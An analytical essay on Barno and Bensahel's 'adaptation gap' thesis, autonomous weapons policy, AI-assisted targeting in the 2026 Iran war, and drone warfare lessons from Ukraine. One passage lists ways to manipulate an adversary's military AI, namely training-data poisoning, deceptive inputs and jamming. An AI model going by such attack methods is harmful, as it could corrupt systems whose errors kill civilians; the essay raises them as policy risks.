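# David Barno on AI, autonomy and the future of warfare

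## Who is David Barno, and what does he mean by the "adaptation gap"?

David Barno (born 1954) is a retired US Army lieutenant general who commanded American and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. Since 2015 he has written regularly about the future of war, nearly always with the political scientist Nora Bensahel. They have covered artificial intelligence, drones, the war in Ukraine and how the Pentagon buys weapons. Their main worry in most of this work is that the United States will prepare carefully for one war, get a different one, and change too slowly to win it. The "adaptation gap" is their term for the difference between the war a military predicted and the war it gets.

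### From the Rangers to the column

Barno graduated from West Point, the Army's officer academy, in 1976 and joined the infantry. He served three tours in Ranger battalions, the Army's elite light infantry, led a Ranger company in the invasion of Grenada in 1983, and parachuted into Panama in December 1989.

In October 2003 Barno went to Kabul to set up a new headquarters. Counterinsurgency, which means defeating an armed rebellion by protecting and winning over the population as well as by fighting, became a mission in Afghanistan only when he set up his command, according to Small Wars Journal. The US military had largely dropped the subject after Vietnam and had no up-to-date doctrine (official written guidance on how to fight) for it. Barno put together a campaign plan from his old West Point class notes on revolutionary warfare, the writings of T. E. Lawrence, a Marine Corps handbook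 on small wars, and two books on Vietnam and Malaya. He had fewer than 20,000 troops, with battalions of 800 soldiers trying to secure provinces the size of Vermont, according to an unpublished account by Army historians summarized in History News Network's *Army Historians Find Early Missteps in Afghanistan*.

Barno retired in 2006, ran a regional studies center at the National Defense University, and moved in 2010 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Bensahel also held a senior position there. She has a doctorate in political science from Stanford. According to the publisher's notes to *Adaptation under Fire*, she also worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Both later moved to American University and then to the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, where they teach a course together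 on military adaptation.

Their column, "Strategic Outpost", began in January 2015 at War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense. Evans (2015), in *Announcing “Strategic Outpost”*, set its guiding question as how the United States and its allies should adapt to defend themselves in a new era. The column ran every other week at first but has since slowed down. War on the Rocks' *David Barno* page lists three columns for 2024, the last a December warning that America is not prepared for a protracted war.

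### The argument

*Adaptation Under Fire* (Oxford University Press, 2020) came out of four years of teaching and research. Barno and Bensahel (2020) summarize the book in *Falling into the Adaptation Gap*.

Barno and Bensahel begin with the failure to predict wars. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, said of America's record since Vietnam in forecasting its next war, "We have never once gotten it right." A twenty-year war in Afghanistan was unimaginable in early 2001, and they think Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea was also unimaginable before it happened. They do not expect better forecasters to solve this, because there are too many possibilities and too much depends on human folly.

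A military has to choose weapons, write doctrine and train officers years before it knows whom it will fight. Its preparations will therefore be wrong to some degree, and the outcome of the war will depend heavily on how fast it notices and adapts.

The idea goes back to the British historian Michael Howard, as Carafano points out in *December 2020 Book Reviews*, published by the Association of the US Army. Barno and Bensahel take Howard to mean that getting doctrine wrong does not matter, provided the military can get it right quickly once war comes. Carafano recalls Howard also saying that doctrine had to be close to right. Greenwald (2021), reviewing *Adaptation Under Fire*, gives a similar version, in which the aim is to avoid being "too badly wrong". If this condition holds, forecasting is still useful, because a smaller error leaves less to correct during the war.

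Barno and his co-author define adaptation as "change in ways that keep pace with environmental demands", as quoted by the Wavell Room team in *#WavellReviews ‘Adaptation under Fire’*. They distinguish it from innovation, which happens in peacetime. Reviewers agree that the two differ in the time available, but disagree about resources. Marlow, reviewing *Adaptation Under Fire* for the Australian Army, reports that wartime adapters have resources but no time, and peacetime innovators the reverse. Huminski (2021), in Diplomatic Courier's *Adaptation Under Fire*, says the peacetime innovators have more resources.

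The name "adaptation gap" is slightly misleading. Barno and Bensahel define the gap by the size of the surprise, so a very adaptable army could face an enormous gap and close it in a month. Greenwald and Huminski both write "adaptability gap", which sounds even more like a shortage of adaptability.

### Is the gap growing?

They think it is, for three reasons. The first is strategic uncertainty. China and Russia want to reshape their regions, Iran and North Korea are volatile, and many hostile acts now fall in a "gray zone" short of open war, where American firepower is of little use. The second is that outer space and cyberspace, which militaries have mostly used to support fighting elsewhere, will become battlefields themselves, and there is no history of such fighting to learn from.

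The last is the pace of technology. They borrow the economist Klaus Schwab's term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies since about 2000, which they had written a column about in 2018. In their view, artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons and autonomous systems are transforming the *character* of war, meaning how people fight it. Strategists trace the distinction between war's character and its *nature* to the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who held that its nature (violent, political, human) stays constant.

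These are reasonable grounds for expecting more surprise, but they don't show a trend, and nobody has measured the gap. Gates's line describes a record of never being right, so it can't show that predictions are getting worse. Barno and Bensahel also note that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, while Pokémon Go took 19 days. But people had to buy a radio, whereas the game was a free download to a phone they already owned, and neither figure is much evidence of how quickly armies field weapons.

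They are more convincing when they explain why the problem is worse for the United States. Its likely enemies mostly prepare for war in one region against one main opponent, while American planners have to prepare for all of those enemies at once, and for nonstate groups as well. The United States is also defending an existing order, so whoever wants to overturn it can choose when and how to attack, and can aim for the kind of war the Americans did not expect. This argument explains why planning is harder for the United States, but it doesn't establish which side would adapt faster once fighting starts. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its ability to adapt is at least as uncertain.

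### Doctrine, technology, leadership

The book sorts adaptation into three areas and tries them out on twentieth-century wars before turning to Iraq and Afghanistan.

The main comparison on doctrine is between the German and French armies after the First World War, in passages that Marginal Revolution's *Adaptation Under Fire* (2020) reprints. German officers practiced what is now called mission command, in which the commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. After exercises they criticized one another bluntly, including senior officers and headquarters, without regard for embarrassment or careers. The French army never made a comparable study of the last war. Its leaders assumed the next one would be much the same, and they built nearly everything around defense with their enormous casualties in mind.

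France's fall in six weeks in 1940 is imperfect evidence for the value of adaptability, because the Germans had also guessed better what the next war would be like. A second comparison, between Israel and Egypt in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, better separates adaptability from prediction. Israeli tank units took heavy losses in the first days from Egyptian infantry with guided missiles, but finished the war on the far side of the Suez Canal. Marlow reports that in both comparisons Barno and Bensahel stress initiative over the accuracy of the initial doctrine.

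Their technology cases are about tanks, including the M4 Sherman, the standard American medium tank of the Second World War. By 1944 it was meeting German tanks with thicker armor and more powerful guns. Marlow describes the Sherman case as a failure to adapt by the institution, not by the soldiers using the tank. She finds this chapter less cohesive than the ones around it.

In his review of *Adaptation under Fire*, Kennedy quotes the book's claim that leadership "may be the most important factor affecting wartime adaptability". Greenwald picks out the book's example of Captain John Abizaid, who changed his company's plan during the invasion of Grenada. Barno led a Ranger company in the same invasion, and Abizaid later ran US Central Command, the headquarters above Barno's in Afghanistan.

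### Good soldiers, slow institutions

Barno and Bensahel found the same split in Iraq and Afghanistan that the Sherman case suggests. Small units adapted well, sometimes brilliantly. When insurgents in Iraq began planting roadside bombs, soldiers and marines used their maintenance shops to make improvised armor for their vehicles, and the best designs spread across the theater. The Army had bought the Apache helicopter for deep attack, or strikes far behind enemy lines, but in early 2002 Apache pilots in Afghanistan were fighting in mountains. They quickly worked out new tactics and used the helicopter for close air support, hitting enemies near friendly troops.

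Barno and Bensahel see "abysmal failures" at higher levels. Some concern equipment, such as mine-resistant vehicles and Palantir's intelligence software, which the services were slow to buy. (The services, such as the Army and Navy, raise and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them in operations.) Their most personal criticism is of General George Casey, who commanded in Iraq from 2004 to 2007. They write that he watched security get worse without ever revisiting his basic assumptions about the campaign, and that this made effective counterinsurgency impossible. They are similarly hard on General David McKiernan, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009. Marlow notes that they explain these failures partly by arguing that senior commanders had absorbed the Army's thinking after Vietnam and found it harder to shake off than junior officers did.

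Huminski thinks they are too easy on the politicians. He argues that Washington did not want to admit that Iraq had an insurgency, and that for nearly four years this reluctance hindered a strategy against it. If he is right, Casey's assumptions were partly those of his superiors.

This argument has some merit, but it does not clear Casey. Two colonels under his command, H. R. McMaster in Tal Afar and Sean MacFarland in Ramadi, were already using counterinsurgency methods before the Army published its new manual in 2006, so Casey had evidence of an alternative inside his own theater. Barno had changed the approach in Afghanistan in 2003, going further toward counterinsurgency than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld liked, so a theater commander did have some room to choose his methods. But he could not supply the troops himself. Kennedy finds the criticism of top commanders especially convincing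 because Barno had been one. Barno is also judging other generals by their failure to adopt a method he had championed.

### Hoffman's version

Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer, published a book on the same question a few months later, and the three authors discussed their work on a War on the Rocks podcast, *Change or Die* (2020). In *Mars Adapting*, Hoffman (2021) attributes a military organization's ability to learn quickly to its leadership, its culture, and its mechanisms for learning lessons and spreading them. He studies one case from each of four services: Navy submarines in the Pacific, the Air Force in Korea, the Army in Vietnam and the Marines in Iraq.

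Hoffman also offers a better account of why small units adapt and institutions do not. Van der Vorm explains in The Strategy Bridge's *Learning in Conflict* that Hoffman uses a distinction from business research. In single-loop learning, people adjust their routines but leave the organization's norms alone, as when they weld armor onto a truck. In double-loop learning, they challenge the norms, for example by admitting that the whole campaign rests on a mistake. Leaders resist this second kind, and Hoffman found cases where it took outside intervention.

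The books differ on culture. Barno and Bensahel don't treat it as a separate factor because, they say, it runs through the other three. Huminski calls the omission puzzling, and Livsey (2021), reviewing *Mars Adapting* for the Naval Review, is "still grappling" with the idea. Hoffman's choice to treat culture separately seems more useful, because two armies can hold identical after-action reviews that produce honest criticism in one and flattery in the other, and that difference needs a name.

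Van der Vorm makes another objection to Hoffman that applies at least as strongly to Barno and Bensahel. Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were limited wars of choice that the services treated as aberrations, and the services might behave differently in a war they thought they could lose. *Adaptation Under Fire* is pessimistic about a future war with China or Russia largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, and it is hard to know how far the experience of those wars applies.

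Kennedy calls the book's concentration on ground forces its biggest flaw. Barno and Bensahel respond that control of land and people still decides most wars and that land forces show adaptation best. That may be right, but two of their three reasons for a growing gap concern space, cyberspace and new technology, where the example of soldiers with welding torches offers little guidance. Hoffman's work on submarines suggests that at least the institutional problem is not limited to armies. Livsey notes that the US Navy needed more than 18 months to fix its faulty torpedoes in the Second World War, while the Germans fixed similar faults in four.

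### Can anyone see it in advance?

Advice to be more adaptable is useful only if adaptability can be observed before a war is decided. The best evidence that it can is the German exercises of the 1920s, where an observer could have watched a junior officer criticize a general's plan and keep his career. Barno and Bensahel apply similar tests to the US military of 2020 and criticize its predictable exercise scenarios, schools that encourage uniform thinking, and an aversion to risk at home bases that undermines mission command. Several of their recommendations, such as unscripted exercises, would make adaptability easier to observe.

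These signs do not yet provide a way to measure adaptability. The authors picked the German army knowing it had succeeded in 1940, and a fair test would also look for armies that held candid exercises and still failed. Greenwald, who teaches at the Joint Advanced Warfighting School, objects that the authors treat all military schools alike, when his own puts students through more than 40 assessments and routinely fails colonels. Carafano adds that the book does not treat training separately, which would supply most of the peacetime evidence, and that some of its history is out of date.

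Serving commanders have the same difficulty. In November 2024 the head of the Australian Army, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, said he was "not assured" that his force could win the battle of adaptation in a major regional war. Marlow cites this remark to explain why the book is of interest in Australia.

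## How do they think AI and autonomous weapons will change war and human judgment?

Barno and Bensahel set out their views most fully in *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), two years before the book. They argued that the next war between great powers may have very little in common with earlier ones, and that machines may make some of the decisions to kill.

Barno and Bensahel begin with He Lei, a retiring Chinese general who had said that China's greatest military weakness was that it had never fought a real war. They partly agree that experience matters. Senior American generals have often served two, three, four or more combat tours, and few militaries can match that. But they think experience also misleads, because people expect the next war to resemble the last one, often without noticing. They conclude that no military has any experience of the kind of war that is coming.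 That was fair in 2018, though Russia and Ukraine have since gained some of that experience.

### Schwab's revolution and the next war

Schwab, who founded the World Economic Forum, counts three industrial revolutions before the present one. The first (1760 to 1840) brought steam, railroads and machine manufacturing, the second (about 1870 to 1914) brought electricity and mass production, and the third brought semiconductors, computers and the internet. He thinks the fourth is more than a continuation of the third, because it is moving exponentially faster and reaches further. Barno and Bensahel found this convincing and complained that little of the discussion had reached the US military.

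The column also relies on a distinction between war's changing character and its constant nature, which people easily confuse. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, said the column was about how the *nature* of war will change, which is the reverse of what Barno and Bensahel argue. AI also makes the distinction somewhat harder to maintain. The political scientist Risa Brooks expects AI to reshape war's character and mentions speculation that it will change war's nature too. If machines take over decisions about killing, the human part of that nature looks less constant. Barno and Bensahel's position is still consistent if war stays human because people start it, direct it and suffer in it, whoever or whatever picks each target, but they don't say this explicitly.

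Barno and Bensahel list five changes, including AI and autonomy, and fighting in space and cyberspace. Fighting there would quickly spread, because forces on land, at sea and in the air depend almost entirely on satellites and computer networks to communicate. By their own account, these two domains came out of the third industrial revolution, which suggests that their argument doesn't depend much on Schwab's scheme.

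Barno and Bensahel take the idea that mass is returning to warfare from T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel. He argues that American forces have traded mass for precision and now rely on small numbers of expensive guided weapons. 3D printing will let many more countries and groups get cheap weapons in quantity, so Barno and Bensahel want the United States to move to smaller, smarter and cheaper ones, especially swarms of autonomous drones. Hammes also thinks swarms may favor the defender, because denying an enemy the use of the air or sea will be easier than using it oneself. In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, Hammes (2020) compares the return of mass with the American Civil War, when mass production and railroads made mass a dominant element on the battlefield. The war in Ukraine is the obvious test of these ideas. The move to cheap autonomous weapons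 is already close to official policy in Washington. The Pentagon wants a new command for cheap uncrewed systems to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Barno and Bensahel also expect a new generation of high-technology weapons, such as railguns, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic missiles. They think China can adopt these more easily because it has fewer old systems to pay for and fewer industries lobbying to keep them. This expectation is in tension with the advice to field large numbers of cheap weapons. Hypersonic missiles are among the most expensive conventional weapons, and they mostly help the attacker, whereas Hammes expects swarms to help the defender. Barno and Bensahel do not explain how to divide a budget between high-technology weapons and cheap ones.

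The remaining change is secret technology, which one side may reveal on the first day of a war and the other may already have compromised. This possibility is a decent reason to want forces that adapt quickly, although nobody can test a prediction that something unpredictable will turn up.

Because history offers so little guidance on AI and autonomous weapons, they want officers to read fiction about future war alongside it. Their suggestions include *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a war with China, and *Kill Decision*, a thriller about autonomous drones. Officers may find possibilities in a novel that they had never considered, but they can't learn from it how likely those possibilities are. Novelists also prefer to write about dramatic failures rather than clerical ones.

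### The argument about killing

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Barno and Bensahel's argument about such weapons takes up only four sentences of the column. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI may make military operations so fast that an effective response requires taking people out of the decision.
2. Adversaries will race to use AI for the advantages it may bring.
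3. A force that insists on a human decision every time could therefore lose, or be destroyed.
4. So letting machines decide to kill people, though "fraught with moral peril", may become necessary to survive.

They imply the third step but do not state it. Their argument is a conditional forecast, and they do not endorse the outcome. They also offer no rule a commander could use to identify the decisions a person must make.

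They raised the problem of AI and the decision to kill in 2018 but, on the published evidence, did not develop it. Outside their writing on drones in Ukraine, it is hard to find a later column, talk or interview in which either of them discusses it at length, though they may well have said more in lectures or on podcasts.

### Which fights are too fast for people?

Some autonomous weapons are clearly already in use. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote American policy on such weapons, gives the example of the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it. When more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic and the gun engages them by itself. Navy ships in the Red Sea have used it against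 Houthi missiles.

So the first step was true decades before 2018. But the Phalanx mostly shoots at missiles, and the argument is weakest where it moves from that to killing people. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that an algorithm can accurately find enemy ships or planes than that it can attack individual people, let alone judge whether someone is a combatant. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest things to build and test, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy suits "cleaner" battlefields. Machines do well against missiles in open sky, where people are most clearly too slow, and worst in a town full of civilians, where a few seconds' delay will often be acceptable.

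Jamming is a better reason for autonomy than speed. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. A drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once the enemy cuts the link, even in a slow fight. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target while communications are down. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after that. Barno and Bensahel warn in the same column that fighting in space and cyberspace could cripple communications, but they never connect that warning to the case for autonomy.

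### Does a rival's use require matching it?

Paul Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Barno and Bensahel were once colleagues. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he describes a possible race in which drone swarms overwhelm human defenders, the defenders respond with more autonomy, and eventually people can't effectively supervise everything the machines are doing and have to trust them.

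This supports the second step well, though it justifies matching mainly in defense. A fleet facing a swarm needs automatic guns, but that doesn't mean it needs its own swarm that picks out human targets.

Militaries may also be able to exploit an enemy's reliance on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, lists the methods in a 2026 paper: poisoning the training data, feeding the system deceptive inputs, and electronic warfare. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into causing an incident, and that the United States might then lose access to bases abroad.

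Barno and Bensahel don't discuss arms control. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want these weapons regulated internationally or banned. Since Barno and Bensahel argue from necessity, they should at least make the case that the great powers wouldn't keep such an agreement, even if that seems likely.

A more serious omission is that autonomous weapons can make mistakes, and they help a force survive only if they hit the right things. In 2003 the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Scharre points out that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot offline and lost its protection for the rest of the invasion.

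The Patriot at least follows rules that engineers can trace. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and ARI warns that they can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from their training. A model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, for example, would do poorly on Russia or Germany. Lindsay (2023) raises a broader doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works within helpful institutions, which war may not provide. The enormous improvement in AI since then only partly answers his objection, which is mostly about war.

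Autonomy is most useful when communications are down, but escalation is also worst then because no one can call the weapon back. Two automated forces that misread each other could be well into a battle before either government knew about it.

### What American policy requires

The official policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Horowitz stresses that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. Senior officials must conduct two extra reviews of some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. Systems that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are exempt.

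Pentagon officials don't always describe it this way. One told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz's office deliberately left that phrase out of the directive. The two accounts are compatible only if "the loop" includes the decision to launch. Deveraux (2026) takes this broad view in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the Army War College. He argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. By that definition, requiring a human in the loop would rule out no weapon. Deveraux's criticism of the directive is more useful. He says it explains how to get a weapon approved for development but gives commanders little guidance on using the weapon.

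On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also aims to make military AI reliable, steerable and controllable. The 90 days ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the requirements described here are those of 2023.

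### Targeting in Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI in a way that Barno and Bensahel do not really anticipate in their argument. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces also mistakenly hit an all-girls school that they had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Nobody has publicly established what part, if any, AI played in that strike.

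A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, though staffs can spend longer than that on each target because they work in parallel and prepare many strikes well in advance. But checking targets takes people, and a longer list means more work. The United States was the attacker and largely set the pace. Some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, do disappear within minutes, but a school doesn't move, so if someone skipped a check on one, they didn't need to do so to survive.

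Barno and Bensahel worried that people would no longer be involved in the decision to strike. In Iran, the risk was that people would approve more targets than they could examine. CSIS proposes treating the software used at every step from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This seems sensible, because a rule that covers only the missile would not address errors in the target list.

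### A minimum in law

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. Those exceptions cover most of the cases in which the first step of Barno and Bensahel's argument holds, so a reader could accept their forecast and still support the law.

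Five seconds may not achieve much. ARI itself argues that operators under pressure tend to trust the machine and rubber-stamp its choices. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a radar track is behaving like an airliner, but it would not have revealed that the records on a building in Iran were out of date. ARI's other proposal, to make suppliers document training data and known failures before they win a contract, might do more about that kind of error.

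By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase somewhat more specific, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. Read strictly, these requirements could rule out Horowitz's missile, which no one can override after launch. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It relies heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

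Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. In early 2026, it refused changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Horowitz, who is not very worried about the revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law. A statute would be harder to change than a directive that is reviewed every year.

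### Commanders and machines

Barno and Bensahel admire mission command in the German army and want more of it in their own, but they do not mention it in the 2018 column, so any implication for AI is an inference.

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose well enough to abandon the plan when it stops serving that purpose, as Captain Abizaid did in Grenada. An autonomous weapon is a little like a good subordinate in that it gets a task and some limits and carries on when the radio fails. But a weapon ordered to hunt bombers in an area will keep hunting them after the reason for doing so has gone. Using one is therefore closer to giving the detailed orders that mission command is supposed to replace. The difference may shrink as AI gets better at interpreting what people want, though the officer who sent the weapon would still be accountable for it.

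Mission command also bears on who should be allowed to activate these weapons. Nervous generals will want to keep that decision for themselves, but Deveraux cautions against holding it at unnecessarily high levels. Barno and Bensahel would probably agree, given their complaints about risk aversion. A captain who has to ask a distant headquarters for permission over a jammed radio gains little from having an autonomous weapon. But the captain also knows less than the headquarters staff about what might widen the war. An attack on the wrong country's ship is much harder to undo than the improvised truck armor Barno and Bensahel praise in Iraq, which was easy to leave to junior soldiers because they could remove a bad design the next day.

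## What lessons do they draw from the war in Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Barno and Bensahel a wartime test of their 2018 forecast that cheap weapons would bring back mass. Two of their columns deal most directly with what the war means for American weapons. One warned the Army about its helicopters in June 2022, and the other warned the Air Force in March 2024 that it was heading for irrelevance. Barno and Bensahel wrote mostly about drones that people steer or aim, and said little about autonomous ones.

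### Five lessons for the Army

Barno and Bensahel (2022), in *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine*, feared that the Army would pick out the lessons that suited its existing plans. They offered five that mostly didn't:

1. Europe should come before Asia in the Army's planning, because ships and aircraft would do most of the fighting in a war with China.
2. The Army may not be able to hide on future battlefields.
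3. Its helicopters may not survive a high-intensity war.
4. It should practice fighting on after crippling losses, which its major exercises rarely involved.
5. It should expand its training of foreign militaries, such as the National Guard program that had paired California with Ukraine since 1993.

They argued that armies would struggle to hide, because outsiders had so easily followed the Russian army. Ukrainians filmed convoys on their phones, commercial satellites photographed them, and anyone with a laptop could look. The US Army also relies on large formations of tanks and fighting vehicles, and better sensors were taking away its advantage at night. They expected AI to make such surveillance deadlier by picking out subtle patterns of movement. They worried at least as much about supply, since an enemy might find convoys and staging bases easier to destroy than fighting units. People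 who served at the Army's training centers told them that exercises rarely simulated these threats realistically because doing so was too disruptive.

Near the front, this has held up very well. In September 2026, a Ukrainian military spokesman put the depth of the "kill zone" at 20 kilometers and said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults (Rushton 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The worry about supply looks even better supported. Ukrainian drones now strike 30 to 100 kilometers behind the lines and force Russia to divert resources to protecting its supply routes (Council on Foreign Relations, *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*).

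But Barno and Bensahel also wrote that the ability to achieve surprise was "evaporating", and that went too far. In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by sending ground forces across the border into Kursk. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 drones from inside Russia, hit five air bases and damaged more than 40 aircraft, according to Politico's *‘Wake-up call’* (2025). It had smuggled the drones in by truck, which made them much easier to hide than a tank battalion.

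### Helicopters

The Army had more than 3,500 helicopters in 2022 and was spending heavily on new ones. Barno and Bensahel pointed out that it had mostly flown them against enemies with no air force and few air defenses. They wrote that Russia was believed to have lost more than 170 helicopters in four months, while the United States had lost fewer than 75 in combat during two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan.

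Russia's reported losses come to about 42 a month, compared with fewer than one every three months for the United States. The Russian figure was close to Ukraine's own claims, and counts based on photographs of wrecks were much lower. The comparison also doesn't account for how often each side flew. But even if Russia lost only a third of the reported number, its monthly rate would still be about 45 times the American one.

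They wanted the Army to move money from its future helicopters to expendable drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. These, along with Air Force and Navy jets, could take over reconnaissance and close air support. Supply drones or ground vehicles could carry cargo. Troops who would once have flown deep behind enemy lines might have to travel in armored vehicles or infiltrate on foot.

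The Army soon did some of this. In February 2024 it canceled its future reconnaissance helicopter after spending $2 billion on it. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, gave much the same reason as Barno and Bensahel, citing Ukraine and the spread of cheap sensors and weapons on uncrewed systems. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units and add cheap drone swarms. But when the Army dropped the reconnaissance helicopter, it kept the new troop carrier meant to replace many of its Black Hawks. Troop carriers are the aircraft most exposed to the dangers Barno and Bensahel described around landing zones.

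Of their alternatives, expendable drones were a good choice, but armored vehicles were not a safe substitute for helicopters. By 2026, a tank driving near the Ukrainian front was likely to be attacked by a drone costing a tiny fraction of its price.

### The lower sky

Barno and Bensahel (2024) wrote about the Air Force in *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance*. The air littoral is the airspace from the ground up to several thousand feet, below where most crewed aircraft fly. Grieco and Bremer say in *Contesting the Air Littoral* that they proposed the term in an Army War College journal in the winter of 2021–22. Kelly Grieco is a security scholar at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and Maximilian Bremer was then an Air Force colonel.

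Barno and Bensahel argued that masses of drones had taken this airspace from crewed aircraft. Ukraine was losing thousands of drones a month and wanted to make a million in 2024, while the United States had small numbers of advanced drones and no reliable defense against small ones. They concluded that the Air Force might find it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve air superiority in future wars. Air superiority, which means controlling the air well enough that the enemy cannot seriously interfere with friendly operations, has been the center of the service's mission for decades.

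Their American example was Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. On January 28, 2024, a one-way attack drone (one that destroys itself on hitting its target) killed three soldiers there. Barno and Bensahel said this ended almost 70 years of American air superiority over every battlefield where US troops had fought. They praised the Army for responding decisively by canceling the helicopter and buying 600 Coyote drones, which shoot down other drones. They wrote that the Air Force was "arguably doing the least".

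They were right about how important drones had become. Ukraine's General Staff says that drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties in September 2026, or about 71 percent, counting soldiers killed or severely wounded. These are one side's numbers, and Rushton explains that Ukrainian units earn points for verified kills, which they exchange for equipment. Drone hits are also easier to verify, because the drone films them, while an artillery crew needs someone else to confirm its hits. But *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), a more skeptical essay, also puts the share due to small drones at up to 70 percent on some parts of the front.

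Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, gives a higher figure, saying that drones make up 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He is counting strikes, not casualties, and it may take several drones to hit one soldier.

Barno and Bensahel were less accurate about how the change came about. Dense ground-based air defenses on both sides, not drones, drove the jets away by making it extremely dangerous to fly crewed aircraft over the front. Drones then filled the airspace. Russian jets still drop glide bombs from a distance. The cause matters for the Air Force, because a service that is better than Russia at destroying air defenses might be able to keep its aircraft over the front.

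### One fighter or 16,000 drones

The column's main evidence against the Air Force's spending is a calculation that T. X. Hammes posted on LinkedIn in February 2024. An F-35A fighter costs about $130 million to deliver and at least $460 million to buy and operate over its life. A Sunflower, a Chinese one-way attack drone, costs about $30,000. Dividing $460 million by $30,000 gives 15,333, which Hammes rounds up to 16,000 drones for each fighter. Only about half of F-35As are fully mission capable at any time, so he counts two aircraft for every one needed and arrives at 32,000 drones (30,667 without the rounding).

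The rounding makes little difference, but the two prices cover different things. The fighter's includes decades of operation, while the drone's seems to cover only the purchase, not crews, launchers or storage. With the fighter's delivery price, the ratio is about 4,300 to one. Doubling for readiness is also generous, because an aircraft that is not *fully* mission capable can often fly some missions. Hammes makes no matching deduction for drones that fail or get shot down. If defenders stopped 80 percent of the 15,333, about 3,070 would arrive.

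More importantly, the fighter comes back. An F-35A that flew 4,000 sorties over its life would cost $115,000 per sortie, excluding bombs, or about the price of four Sunflowers. Most of those sorties would be for training, whereas a drone can stay in a warehouse until it is needed. The fighter also carries far heavier weapons, can search for moving targets, and can fight other aircraft. The gap in range is smaller than one might expect, because a one-way drone can use all its fuel to reach its target.

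Hammes is probably right on the narrower question he ended with, which purchase creates more problems for air defense. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* reports that early in the war, when Russia's attacks were small, Ukraine routinely shot down 80 to 100 percent of its Shaheds, propeller-driven one-way drones of Iranian design. The drones became more effective as the attacks grew. Even a drone that fails can be worth launching. Grieco and Bremer report that US warships were firing $2.1 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

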